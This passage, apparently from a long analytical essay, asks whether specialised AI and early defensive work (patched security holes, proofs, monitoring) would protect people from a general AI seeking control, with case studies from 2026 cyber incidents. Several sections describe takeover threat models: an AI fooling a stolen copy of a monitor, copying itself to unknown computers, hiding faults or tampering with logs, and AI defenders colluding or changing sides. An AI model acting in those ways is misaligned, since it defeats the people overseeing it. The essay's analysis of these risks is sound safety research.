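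Human and AI forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Neither would have given people a good estimate of how long their head start would last.

Betting on a market is a little closer to a long task, because the bettor has to keep making good decisions with real money. Hindustan Times reports that the startup FutureSearch made about 6% on $100,000 in roughly three months by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. A developer of another AI forecaster, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the market's sixth-best return ever, so luck probably had a lot to do with it. Both bettors did well with a specialised AI, but neither case involved a plan that took years to produce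 results.

### Speed, copies and coordination

Even if there is a limit to how good planning can get, a general AI might win by doing the same things faster. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, estimates that an AI does in half an hour the research and analysis that would take the author a week, which makes it 80 times as fast if the week is 40 hours. People who use an AI forecaster get this speed too, but they can't speed up their own reading of the answer or their decision about what to do in the same way.

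Copying has a similar limit. A general AI could run many copies of itself, each with everything the original knows. A thousand copies could do far more than one on work that divides into parts, such as searching a million lines of code. But they may add little to its judgement. In the summer contest, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points a question, which was much worse than the ten best bots did. Csaszar and colleagues likewise found that averaging many forecasts didn't beat the best model. Copies of one AI would also tend to make the same mistakes.

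Coordination may give a general AI a bigger advantage than strategic skill. Csaszar and colleagues list ways organisations spoil good judgement, for example when managers filter what reaches the top or rivals slant their reports. Copies of one AI with the same goal would have less reason to mislead each other. Barak and Edelman argue that since the invention of language, humanity's achievements have depended much more on how people pool what they know than on any one person's intelligence. If that is right, an AI that pools knowledge better than companies and governments do could pull ahead even if it were no better at strategy than a good chief executive.

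### Which tasks would decide a struggle for control

Narayanan and Kapoor think human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, because few jobs need fast reactions or long calculations done quickly. When a job does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automated system for the fast part and keep people in charge overall. How well this would work against a general AI depends on what the AI would have to do to gain control. The paces below are rough judgements.

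| Task | Usual time between moves | Could people approve each step? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breaking into computers, or stopping a break-in | Seconds to hours | Rarely |
| Making money | Milliseconds in trading, months in most businesses | Only in the slower kinds |
| Developing a pathogen or weapon | Days to months, because of experiments | Yes for experiments, no for the calculations between them |
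| Winning over officials or voters | Weeks to years | Yes |
| Building factories and robots | Months to years | Yes |

Most of the work a takeover might involve is slow. Barak and Edelman's examples include setting up companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. An AI can't make concrete set or voters change their minds 80 times as fast. People with good specialised systems would therefore have time to think between steps and could plausibly keep pace, provided they notice what the AI is doing.

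Breaking into computers is different, and it could be an early step in almost any of the others, since it can bring an AI money, secrets and more computers to run on. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an AI each make one decision a minute, and that a person needs ten minutes to check a decision. A defence that made decisions at the same pace, with a person approving each one, would need 10,000 people on duty at all times. If people checked only one decision in a hundred, 100 of them would be enough, but the rest of the decisions would go unchecked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that approval of every action would usually become a formality, or that a less careful competitor would win. They prefer monitoring, limits on what each system can access, and automatic cut-offs when something goes wrong.

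The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls help while AI is close to the human level, but doubts they would work against something much more capable. It compares them to ordinary password security, which stops a common thief but not a determined intelligence agency. Automatic defences can act as fast as an attacker, but people have to decide beforehand what the defences may do, and a capable attacker will look for a case nobody considered. If people can restore a system from a backup, they may be able to recover from such an attack at their own pace, but not if the AI has already copied itself to computers they don't know about.

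## Whether specialised AI used early for defence would protect people

People would have much less need to keep pace with a general AI if they had done most of their defensive work before it existed. If a power company had already used a specialised AI scanner to find and repair security holes, it wouldn't have to outperform a general AI that later got the same scanner, because those holes would be gone.

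This argument from timing can fail if the head start is too short for the defensive work, or if that work loses its value once the general AI has the same tools.

### Drexler's prepared world

Drexler gives a reason to expect a head start. His model, comprehensive AI services, starts from how people develop AI now. They pick a task and build a system, which he calls a service, that does it with limited time and resources. Translation is his standard example. A translation system might contain more knowledge of history and chemistry than any person has, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another.

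AI research also consists of tasks, so he expects developers to automate it piece by piece, until some services can build others whenever a new task needs one. Together the services can then do nearly everything a general AI could do, although no single system pursues its own goal across all those tasks.

If AI develops in this way, people will have superhuman help in nearly every field before they face a superhuman agent. Drexler thinks people discussing AI risk have usually assumed a world without such help. He uses a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI has a "superpower" only if it is far better than the rest of civilisation at some strategic task, such as hacking. An AI could be a better hacker than anyone alive today and still lack this superpower, because other people's AI systems might be nearly as good.

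Drexler then sketches how such a world could prepare. AI services would compete as attackers and defenders in simulations to find out which attacks are possible and how to stop them. People would build the defences that worked, with plenty of computing power and equipment to spare. After that, surveillance would limit the weapons or factories any untrusted party could have, and security services would step in when a threat developed. AI would handle whatever needed a fast response, while people chose the strategy at their own pace. He calls the early part "unopposed preparation" because no hostile superhuman agent is there to interfere. He admits this is only an abstract sketch, and he leaves open who would run the surveillance and under what law.

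*Book Review*, Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post on Drexler's report, suggests how specialised AI might defend people against a rogue agent. Superhuman anomaly detectors might notice the agent, strategic planners might work out how to get rid of it, and military research systems might design weapons to fight it. All of these would do their main work after the agent had appeared, so unlike the power company's repairs, they would have to beat it.

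### Lasting and continuing defences

A lasting defence, such as a repaired security hole, keeps working after the people who made it stop working on it. A continuing defence, such as monitoring a network for intruders, works only while somebody does it well enough to stop the current attacker.

Suppose a company's software has 100 security holes, and its scanner can find 90 of them. The company also has a monitor that catches 90% of attempted break-ins. During the head start, the engineers repair all 90 holes. Then a general AI steals copies of both programs. The scanner is useless to the AI because every hole it can find has been repaired. But the AI can test thousands of break-ins against the copied monitor on its own computers, then use only the ones that the monitor misses. The company's unchanged monitor would then catch almost none of the attempted break-ins, down from 90%.

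The company could retrain the monitor, but then it would have to stay ahead of the AI every day. A defence with a 99.9% chance of holding on any given day has about a 69% chance of lasting a year and less than a 3% chance of lasting ten. Defenders might stay ahead if they had some other lasting advantage, such as far more computers than the AI, and Drexler assumes that they would. Without one, defences that have to be kept up continually fail once the opponent has the same tools and uses them better.

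Many defences fall in between. A vaccine stockpile works for years against the virus it was made for, until the doses expire. But an AI that designs proteins might be able to alter the virus so that the vaccine fails. An air filter that removes particles of a certain size is harder to defeat, because it works whichever virus the particles carry.

In software, the most durable defence is a mathematical proof. Drexler's example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its code does what its specification says. He describes guarantees of this kind as unhackable, which slightly overstates them. The proof covers only what is in the specification, depends on the hardware working as described, and doesn't prevent an employee from giving away a password. Within those limits, a cleverer attacker has no advantage, because there is no hole to find. Ordinary repairs don't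 offer this assurance. In the example above, they leave ten holes that a better scanner might find.

So engineers would still need to watch for intruders, cut off infected machines and restore them from backups. Repairs and proofs leave fewer routes to watch.

An obvious objection is that defenders have to close every hole, while an attacker needs only one. Suppose the AI has a 5% chance of getting through any given hole before somebody stops it, and that the holes are independent. With n holes left, the company stays safe with probability 0.95ⁿ:

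| Holes left | Chance that the company stays safe |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 1 | 95% |

Repairing half the security holes in a system achieves very little, since most of the benefit comes from the last repairs. Early defence therefore protects people only if the defenders are thorough, or if a single hole doesn't get an attacker very far. Engineers can limit how far one hole gets an attacker by dividing a network into parts that check each other's requests, so that an intruder has to find several holes in a row. Partial defence is harder to make useful across different fields, because an AI that found no holes in software could use a pathogen instead.

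### How long the head start would last

Drexler warns that the services could also build a dangerous agent. In his model the services come before the agent, but there may be no time between them, because a careless developer could order the agent as soon as the services could build it.

Drexler thinks there would be little reason to build a general agent, since the services could already do its work. Alexander expects that a service that suggests plans for people to carry out would be less effective than an agent that acts, so people will be under pressure to build the agent. He says he doesn't understand why Drexler disagrees. Developers in 2026 do sell agents, and they didn't wait for a complete set of services first. But no AI can yet overpower humanity, and AI can already find security holes, so people have some time to use it for defence.

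In Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo was sympathetic to part of the model. He thought AI services would probably replace people at most difficult cognitive jobs well before any single system outperformed people at nearly everything. But he expected unified agents to overtake collections of services in the end, because many tasks don't divide neatly into parts. To write about Drexler's ideas, for instance, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He also argued that different tasks draw on many of the same abilities, so rebuilding them for each service is wasteful, and that systems that learn their own internal structure tend to beat systems whose parts people have designed.

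The general models of 2026 largely bear him out, since one model now does work that Drexler's picture would have given to dozens of services. (Drexler's definition is about bounded tasks, so a general model that translates a page on request still provides a service. It just isn't a specialised system.)

If Ngo is right, a collection of services that monitors networks will eventually lose to a unified agent. But the agent can't reopen a repaired security hole by being cleverer than the program that found it, so his prediction matters much less for lasting defences. His doubts about global coordination are a bigger problem for Drexler. Ngo says we shouldn't rely on such coordination to stop people from building dangerous agents, because people are generally bad at it. Worldwide surveillance of factories and weapons would need coordination on a similar scale.

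An AI might also go around the defences. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd considers a world in which many people own AIs that follow orders and can improve themselves. He thinks the first owner to order an attack would probably win, even if AI had made networks much more secure. The attacking AI could hide, build factories that make more factories, and improve itself until it had a weapon nobody was ready for. It could do this underground, or far from Earth if necessary. A general AI with its own aims could follow the same plan.

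Repaired software would make it harder for such an AI to steal the money and machines for its first factory, but wouldn't stop it once it had its own factories. Finding them would take constant physical surveillance everywhere. A commenter on *Drexler on AI Risk*, a post about the report, concludes that either most people can't have full access to AI services, or protective systems will have to cover everywhere that anyone could send a machine. That seems roughly right for an AI that can build industry in secret, but ordinary inspections might be enough for one that still needs human suppliers and an electricity connection.

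One state might also get far ahead. Drexler notes that if AI research speeds up and the best research tools are private, a wide gap could open between the leader and everyone else. If the leader's AI then turned against people, defenders in other countries would have worked with weaker tools than the AI has. If every tenfold increase in computing power turned up half of the remaining security holes, an opponent with 100 times the defenders' computing power would find three-quarters of the holes they had missed. It would still find none in software soundly proved to have none. The leader could also easily help everyone else if it wanted to, because copying a repair takes very little effort.

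### AI defenders that change sides

People might be ahead in every respect and still lose if their AI defenders joined the other side. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes a future in which AI systems run factories, write most code and make most trades. Much of this has become too complicated for people to follow, so AI systems also do most of the monitoring and law enforcement, and would fight any war. He doesn't think this is bad in itself, and his optimistic futures include it too, with good AI keeping bad AI in check. The outcome depends on whether the AI systems that act as guards also come to want power over people.

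He thinks many of these AIs could go wrong together, because developers train them in similar ways. If that training taught them to hide faults, like the coder that tampers with logs, the most extreme way to do so would be to take control from people, since nobody could then lower the reward afterwards.

Drexler proposes having many different AI systems criticise each other. He argues that collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. This approach should work well when the systems' faults differ, but less well if most of them are versions of a few general models, because they might then share the same fault.

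Specialised defenders have fewer ways to deceive people because they are narrow, and this probably also makes them less likely to turn against the people they protect. A program that only sorts network traffic into normal and suspicious has no information about who governs the country. Christiano says his argument applies to a particular class of AI systems, and that others will do simple things that people understand well. An attacker could still fool or corrupt the traffic program, so people couldn't trust it completely. But it wouldn't start an uprising, and a fault in it would be unlikely to appear at the same time in an unrelated program that screens DNA orders.

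Some defensive work is broad, which makes it hard to leave to specialised AI. Alexander points out that an AI planning a defence against nuclear attack would have few past cases to learn from, and would need something like the common sense that people get from knowing about many fields. An AI deciding whether to shut down a hospital's network during a new kind of attack would have the same problem. Ongoing defences often involve decisions like this, so people have a reason to use general AI for them, which is more likely to defect.

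Lasting defences depend less on the loyalty of the AI that helps build them. When a scanner reports a security hole, it can supply an input that triggers the fault, and an engineer can run that input to confirm it. A small, simple program can check a mathematical proof, whatever wrote it. A disloyal AI could leave some holes unreported or hide a new one in a repair, and scanners from several developers would catch only some of these. Still, people can build lasting defences with an AI they only partly trust, and then switch it off.

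### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Cybersecurity in 2026 is the best test of these ideas so far, because defenders and attackers both had capable AI. Defenders had begun looking for flaws early. In June, The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) described a search across many projects written in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. An engineer wrote inputs that reproduced the suspected faults, and each project's maintainers decided whether a finding was a security hole, an ordinary bug or a false alarm. The British government's Project DROMOS similarly uses leading AI models to search government code. Its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

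ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Calif found two critical flaws in PHP itself in August. The flaws could let an attacker read a server's memory or even take over the server. The researchers had help from an AI model, though a person chose where to look, starting from a similar bug from 2004. Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, a Czech report, says the faulty code dates back to at least 2012 and that three independent teams found the flaws within about five weeks. Once several groups had good enough AI, they could all find flaws that had gone undetected for 14 years, so defenders may get a head start of only weeks on flaws like these.

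The repair took longer than that. Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026) dates the first report to 1 August, and PHP released the fixes 81 days later, on 21 October. Somebody had already tried to use the flaws on 17 October. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years, but hadn't seen it as urgent and couldn't agree on how to fix it without breaking other people's software. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). The team needed people to make the repairs, and a better scanner wouldn't have helped it much.

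News of the flaws leaked a day before the release. *PHP2Shell* (2026), from Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, reports that tools named after the bug were scanning websites more than nine hours before the fix came out. Senders labelled about a third of the requests as defensive, but an owner checking a server and an attacker choosing a target can send much the same request.

Server operators still had to install the fix. The hosting company Webglobe told Lupa.cz that it updated the supported versions of PHP across its 1,200 servers in about three hours, but spent all of the next day on the oldest versions, for which it had to write fixes itself. About 73% of PHP installations worldwide were running versions that were no longer supported. Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026) reports that the scanning service Censys still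 counted more than 34.4 million vulnerable installations on 23 October, two days after the release. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* warns that installing the fix does nothing about passwords and keys that attackers have already stolen through the hole.

Even so, things went fairly well. About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. In the most serious break-in described in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026), attackers took control of 24 firewalls.

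The mild outcome was partly luck, because an attack that works on one server usually fails on the next until somebody adapts it. When Hacktron tested whether AI could adapt the attack, the leading models succeeded within hours and the open models it tried failed. Hacktron expects that gap to narrow. A general AI better than any human hacker would presumably adapt the attack quickly, and in October it would have had millions of unrepaired servers to choose from. The mild outcome is therefore poor evidence of what such an AI could do. But even that AI could not have used these two holes on servers that had been repaired.

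### The attacks of autumn 2026

In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) reports that the attackers combined software that organisations use to test their own defences with cheap open models, or with other models accessed through illegal resellers. Some of the testing software is free to download, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

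The report is good evidence for the view that attackers will simply use the same tools as defenders, although the autumn attackers mostly managed without discovering new flaws. UA.News says they mostly looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords. It also says AI can now find in minutes a weakness that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. In 2025, the NCSC forecast that the most significant development would be AI that helps people discover and exploit flaws in code. The PHP flaws fit that forecast more closely than the autumn attacks do.

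Any of the victims could have run the same testing software first and then changed its own passwords so that an attacker couldn't guess them. Many organisations don't get round to it. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames weaknesses that people have tolerated for far too long. The evidence from the autumn therefore supports the argument from timing in principle, but it also suggests that people often don't use the time well.

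Repairing code cannot prevent many attacks. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) cites the NCSC's annual report, which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of these were phishing, in which an attacker tricks somebody into giving access, and the misuse of valid accounts. Fixing PHP code would not prevent either. Passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device, would help with both and are closer to a lasting defence.

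Britain's Cyber Shield is a five-year programme to build a continuing, automated defence on a national scale. Futurescot reports that it will use agents built on leading AI models to identify and respond to threats. This may well be necessary, since people can't answer automated attacks by hand. But it is also the kind of system that Christiano worries about, because it relies on general AI to guard a country's networks.

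### What the evidence says about specialised AI

Most of the AI in these cases was general. Tom's Hardware credits the discovery of the PHP flaws to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, and the autumn attackers put open general models inside specialised testing software. So the events of 2026 don't show that specialised AI protects people, only that people can use AI to find and fix a flaw before most attackers get to it. The fix works equally well whichever kind of AI found the flaw.

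The kind of AI has more effect on how long a head start defenders get. If general models are the best at finding flaws, defenders get their best tools from the same line of development that may lead to a dangerous general AI, and they get them late. Attackers can also rent those models, or wait for an open one that is nearly as good. A specialised program that found flaws equally well, and could do nothing else, might have given defenders years to work before a dangerous AI arrived. It would have leaked to criminals eventually, but they would have found fewer flaws with each year that defenders kept using the program.

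## Whether specialised AI makes a general AI more or less likely to be built

The head start lasts only until somebody builds a dangerous general AI, and specialised AI may affect whether and when that happens. It could satisfy customers who would otherwise pay for a general AI, but it could also help developers build one.

### Tools in place of a general AI

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments stop companies from building AI that is at once highly autonomous, broadly general and at least as intelligent as the best humans. He would allow systems that lack one of these properties, though he thinks those with the other two would need careful management. He counts AlphaGo and self-driving cars as tools because they are narrow. His tools also include much more than specialised AI, such as a strong general model that isn't autonomous because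 it only answers questions.

Hard limits on the computing power used to train or run an AI would rule out the most extreme systems. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce these limits because only a few companies make the necessary chips, and the chips can contain locks. Developers who stayed under the limits but still combined all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had been careful. They would have a financial reason to leave one property out, because they would then be liable only when at fault.

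Aguirre doesn't think people would lose much by building specialised AI instead of general AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he points out that the world already has nuclear physicists, so better nuclear physics requires good tools, not an artificial physicist. He accepts, though, that cures for many diseases would come later. Karl von Wendt's *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* (2023) makes a similar case and rates AlphaFold's value to humanity well above that of language models. Von Wendt accepts that many specialised systems might cost more to develop than one self-improving general AI, and that together they could never match it.

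These claims are about what humanity would gain, but companies decide what to build based on what they can sell. Aguirre himself says companies want general AI because it could replace workers and capture a large share of the roughly $100 trillion that the world economy produces each year. A drug company that buys AI for designing proteins still has to pay its biochemists. Because specialised AI leaves much of the demand for replacing workers unmet, good specialised tools would probably do more to make a ban on general AI acceptable than to remove the need for one.

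Carlsmith gives some reasons why the market might favour specialised systems even without a ban. Translating text and classifying proteins don't seem to require an AI that makes plans. Factories benefit from specialised workers and may benefit from specialised AI in the same way. Buyers may also avoid systems that could turn on them. He adds that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding of the world that one might have expected them to need. He still thought planning systems would be in demand, because so much valuable work involves figuring out how to achieve a result in an unfamiliar situation.

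### Why agents tend to replace tools

Customers who start with tool AIs may later switch to agents. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents are better than tools at getting things done and at learning.

The argument about getting things done uses Amdahl's law, a formula for how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes up a share h of the time, and the machine's part becomes m times as fast, then

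Speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / m)

Suppose a trading program and the person who approves its trades each take one second. Making the program 100 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.98 times as fast, and the person now accounts for 99% of the time. Removing the person would then make trading about 100 times faster still. Each improvement to the tool therefore gives its owner a stronger reason to take people out of the process. Branwen adds that customers mostly want results rather than advice, as when someone asks for directions because they want to reach their destination.

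The argument about learning is that an agent can choose what to look at next, while a tool learns from whatever data its developers give it. Suppose a drug works only above some dose, and researchers want to find that dose to within a thousandth of the possible range. A program that learns from randomly chosen doses needs on the order of a thousand results. A program that picks each dose can test the middle of the remaining range every time and needs only ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. Branwen's example is AlphaGo, which reached professional level by predicting the moves in human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

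Branwen also gives a proof that the best agent is never worse than the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool when acting doesn't help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also leaves out the harm an agent might do, which a sensible buyer would consider.

But an agent can still be specialised, as AlphaGo was even after learning from its own games. If the trading firm removed its human approver, its program would become an agent but stay just as specialised. Branwen's essay therefore gives good reason to doubt that AI will consist mostly of tools, but weaker reason to doubt that it will consist mostly of specialised systems. Developers do have some reason to make programs more general, because a program can do more if it controls more of what surrounds it. A drug-design program that chose its own experiments would do better if it could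 also read papers, order supplies and write software, which would make it fairly general.

### Specialised systems that add up to a general one

A company could also build something like a general AI from specialised parts. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning this way. One program proposes plans, and another predicts their effect on earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. None of these programs has the goal of raising the company's earnings, but together they do what a planning agent does. The company would have designed the system to plan, so this ability would not have to emerge by accident.

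People could do some of these jobs themselves, which Carlsmith thinks might be a useful check. Keep The Future Human favours combined systems in which no part comes close to general AI and people can follow how the parts work together. But Carlsmith notes that a person's involvement may make no difference unless it constrains what the whole system does.

In his comments on Drexler at Thinking Complete, Richard Ngo expects pressure for efficiency to remove people from such systems. A company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's way of carrying it out. It might then give the two AIs together an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

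Ngo also worries about the program that decides which services to use. To combine services for unplanned tasks, this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow complicated plans over long periods. If it had its own goal, it could use the services to pursue it. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer itself out of limited services. They would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

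So far, developers have mostly used unified systems. The agents that ran the protein programs in the Virtual Lab were language models, and so are the agents that companies now sell to operate other software. This makes Ngo's overseer look more realistic than a general AI built entirely from narrow parts. Specialised systems can still bring a general AI closer by handling tasks that a general model does poorly. For example, a model that is poor at designing proteins can call a program that is good at it.

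### Help with building a general AI

Some specialised systems directly help AI development. Branwen lists programs that lay out the circuits on a chip, choose settings for compilers (which translate code into machine instructions), control the cooling of data centres and search for better neural-network designs. All of these can make computing power cheaper or more productive, and general AI uses a lot of it.

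Amdahl's law limits how much such tools can speed up research. If laying out circuits takes 10% of the time needed to develop a new chip, a program that does it instantly shortens the work by only 10%. A specialised tool could save much more time if it removed the slowest step, but AI research has many steps and a narrow tool covers few of them.

General models help with a wider range of AI research tasks than specialised systems do. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The amount of text a model writes is a poor measure of scientific progress, but OpenAI's researchers clearly rely heavily on general models. Much of AI's current help with AI research would therefore remain if nobody built another specialised system.

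Cheap, powerful tools might also let a small group build a general AI. Suppose each group able to build one has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, regardless of the law. With 10 such groups, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. With 100 groups, it is 63%. The need for enormous amounts of hardware currently keeps the number of groups small, and Aguirre's limits depend on that need. He admits that the limits might not work for long, because the computing power required for a given performance at image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general AI followed the same trend, developers would need only 1% of the original computing power to get the same performance after five years. Specialised programs that find more efficient designs would make Aguirre's limits fail sooner.

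### What investors and users chose in 2025 and 2026

Investors have put far more money into general AI than into most specialised fields. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, private investment in AI companies reached $344.7 billion in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total. Nearly half went to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Companies working on AI infrastructure, models, research and governance received $143.2 billion, while medical, pharmaceutical, self-driving and robotics companies together received about $38 billion.

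These categories don't neatly separate general AI from specialised AI, because a data centre can run both and many medical companies build their products on general models. The figures also leave out what established drug companies spend on their own systems. Still, there is no sign in them that specialised AI is drawing money away from general AI. Investment in generative AI more than tripled in 2025, and investment in everything else rose too, by up to 84%. Both might have grown because investors were excited about AI in general, so we can't tell from the figures what investors would have funded without specialised AI.

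Users have moved from chatbots to agents very quickly. OpenAI released Codex, an agent for writing software, in April 2025. Johnston and colleagues found that its weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. They compared how much text each group of users generated with Codex and with ChatGPT:

| Users, June 2026 | Codex's share of the output | Share of users who had used Codex in the past 28 days |
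| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | 16.5% | Under 1% |
| Organisations | 63.3% | 17.3% |
| OpenAI staff | 99.8% | Nearly all |

Most of these researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and OpenAI's staff are not typical. But the organisations are ordinary customers, and a minority of their users already generated most of the output through an agent.

The same change happened on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models. Inc. Russia reports that in February 2026 agents there began to use more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, than people did. Later in the year agents used about five times as many as people, 7.3 trillion against 1.4 trillion. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from rereading text the model had already seen, so their total overstates how much new work they did. The figures from Codex don't have this problem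 because they count only output.

The agents can now also do longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs. For GPT-5, added in August 2025, the estimate was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, which suggests that the newest agents were near or beyond that limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length had earlier doubled about every seven months. At that rate, getting from GPT-5's level to 16 hours would have taken about 20 months, but only nine had passed. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work.

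People still start most of this work, though. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) describes an analysis by economists at Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses. If agents worked all week without people, Sunday would account for about 14% of businesses' AI use. Its share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card payments. The economists concluded that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours. So Branwen seems to have been right that customers would prefer agents, but companies haven't yet taken people out of the process as much as he and Ngo expected.

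### General models used for one task

Much of the apparent demand for specialised AI is demand for general AI. A hospital might buy a program trained only to read scans, or it might rent a general model and use it only for scans. Patients may notice no difference, but if the hospital rents the general model, its money goes to a company that is developing general AI and can help pay for the next model.

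Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 80% of it from customers who paid by usage. Many of those customers presumably wanted help with only one kind of work, such as writing code. If they had bought specialised programs instead, Anthropic would have had less money to develop general AI.

A general model is also easy to put to new uses. OpenAI designed Codex for programmers, but Johnston and colleagues found that its use was growing faster among non-programmers, who had it write documents and analyse data. A protein-structure predictor can't spread to other kinds of work in this way. Aguirre would allow passive general models as tools, but they could spread this way, and developers can easily turn them into agents. A world full of these tools would therefore be much closer to general AI than a world full of protein predictors and chess engines.

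The argument that AI tools reduce demand for general AI is therefore stronger for truly specialised systems than for tools in Aguirre's wider sense. Specialised AI also shouldn't be blamed for the growth of agents in 2026, which came almost entirely from general models.

### How this factor can reverse the verdict

In the earlier model of a tool that both sides can use, the tool lowered the AI's chance of winning from 67% to 60% in the ratio form and raised it from 60% to 77% in the difference form. Suppose that, without specialised AI, the chance that somebody builds a general AI is 50%, and that the chance that it seeks control is 40% in every case. The overall risk is then:

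| Situation | Chance that somebody builds it | Risk, ratio form | Risk, difference form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No specialised AI | 50% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| Specialised AI doesn't affect building | 50% | 12.0% | 15.4% |
| Specialised AI mostly reduces demand | 35% | 8.4% | 10.8% |
| Specialised AI mostly speeds development | 60% | 14.4% | 18.5% |

In the difference form, specialised AI leaves people worse off once a hostile AI exists, but it still lowers the overall risk if it cuts the chance of building one to below about 39%. In the ratio form, specialised AI helps people in the conflict, but it raises the overall risk if it pushes the chance of building a hostile AI above about 56%. That rise of about six percentage points could easily go unnoticed, since nobody can estimate the chance that precisely.

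The chance that somebody builds a general AI also depends on the period considered. If specialised AI halved the yearly chance from 5% to 2.5%, the chance within ten years would fall from 40% to 22%, but the chance within a century would fall only from 99% to 92%. Over a century, the main benefit would be more time before a general AI is built.

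## Which measurements would decide the question

The calculations so far have used invented numbers for how much people and a general AI each gain from a specialised tool. Researchers could measure the real gains by giving people and a general AI the same tasks, with the tool and without it. With 100 tasks, the results might look like this (these numbers are invented too):

| | Successes without the tool | Successes with it | Gain in points | Gain in proportion |
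| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 20 | 50 | 30 | 2.5 times |
| General AI | 40 | 80 | 40 | 2 times |

The AI gains more in points and people gain more in proportion, so both sides of the dispute could cite this table. Proportions also depend on which tasks the researchers picked. If they added 100 easy tasks that both people and the AI always complete, people would go from 120 successes to 150, or 1.25 times as many, and the AI would go from 140 to 180, or 1.29 times as many. The AI would then gain more on both measures, although neither's abilities had changed.

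To interpret the scores, we need to know how they affect who wins. Suppose each task is to find one of 100 security holes in a company's software, and people search first and repair what they find before the AI looks for a way in. People repair 20 holes without the tool and 50 with it. If the holes they miss are no harder for the AI than the rest, the AI finds 40% of the remaining 80 without the tool, which is 32, and 80% of the remaining 50 with it, which is 40, so the tool makes the company less safe. But if both sides search at once, at rates that match their scores, and each hole goes to whoever finds it first, the tool raises people's share of the holes found from 33% to 38%.

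Some results would be informative even without such a rule. If the AI scored 80 with or without the tool, it would already have the skill, and only people would gain from the tool. If people scored 20 either way, the difficulty of using the tool would have cancelled its benefit to them, and it could help only the AI.

### Trials that contain part of the experiment

Most trials measure only how access to AI changes human performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives this as the usual meaning of "uplift". The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured uplift, as did a larger trial at Amazon, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). In the Amazon trial, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues had non-experts plan simulated attacks with four types of weapon. They confirmed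 a material benefit from AI only for radiological weapons.

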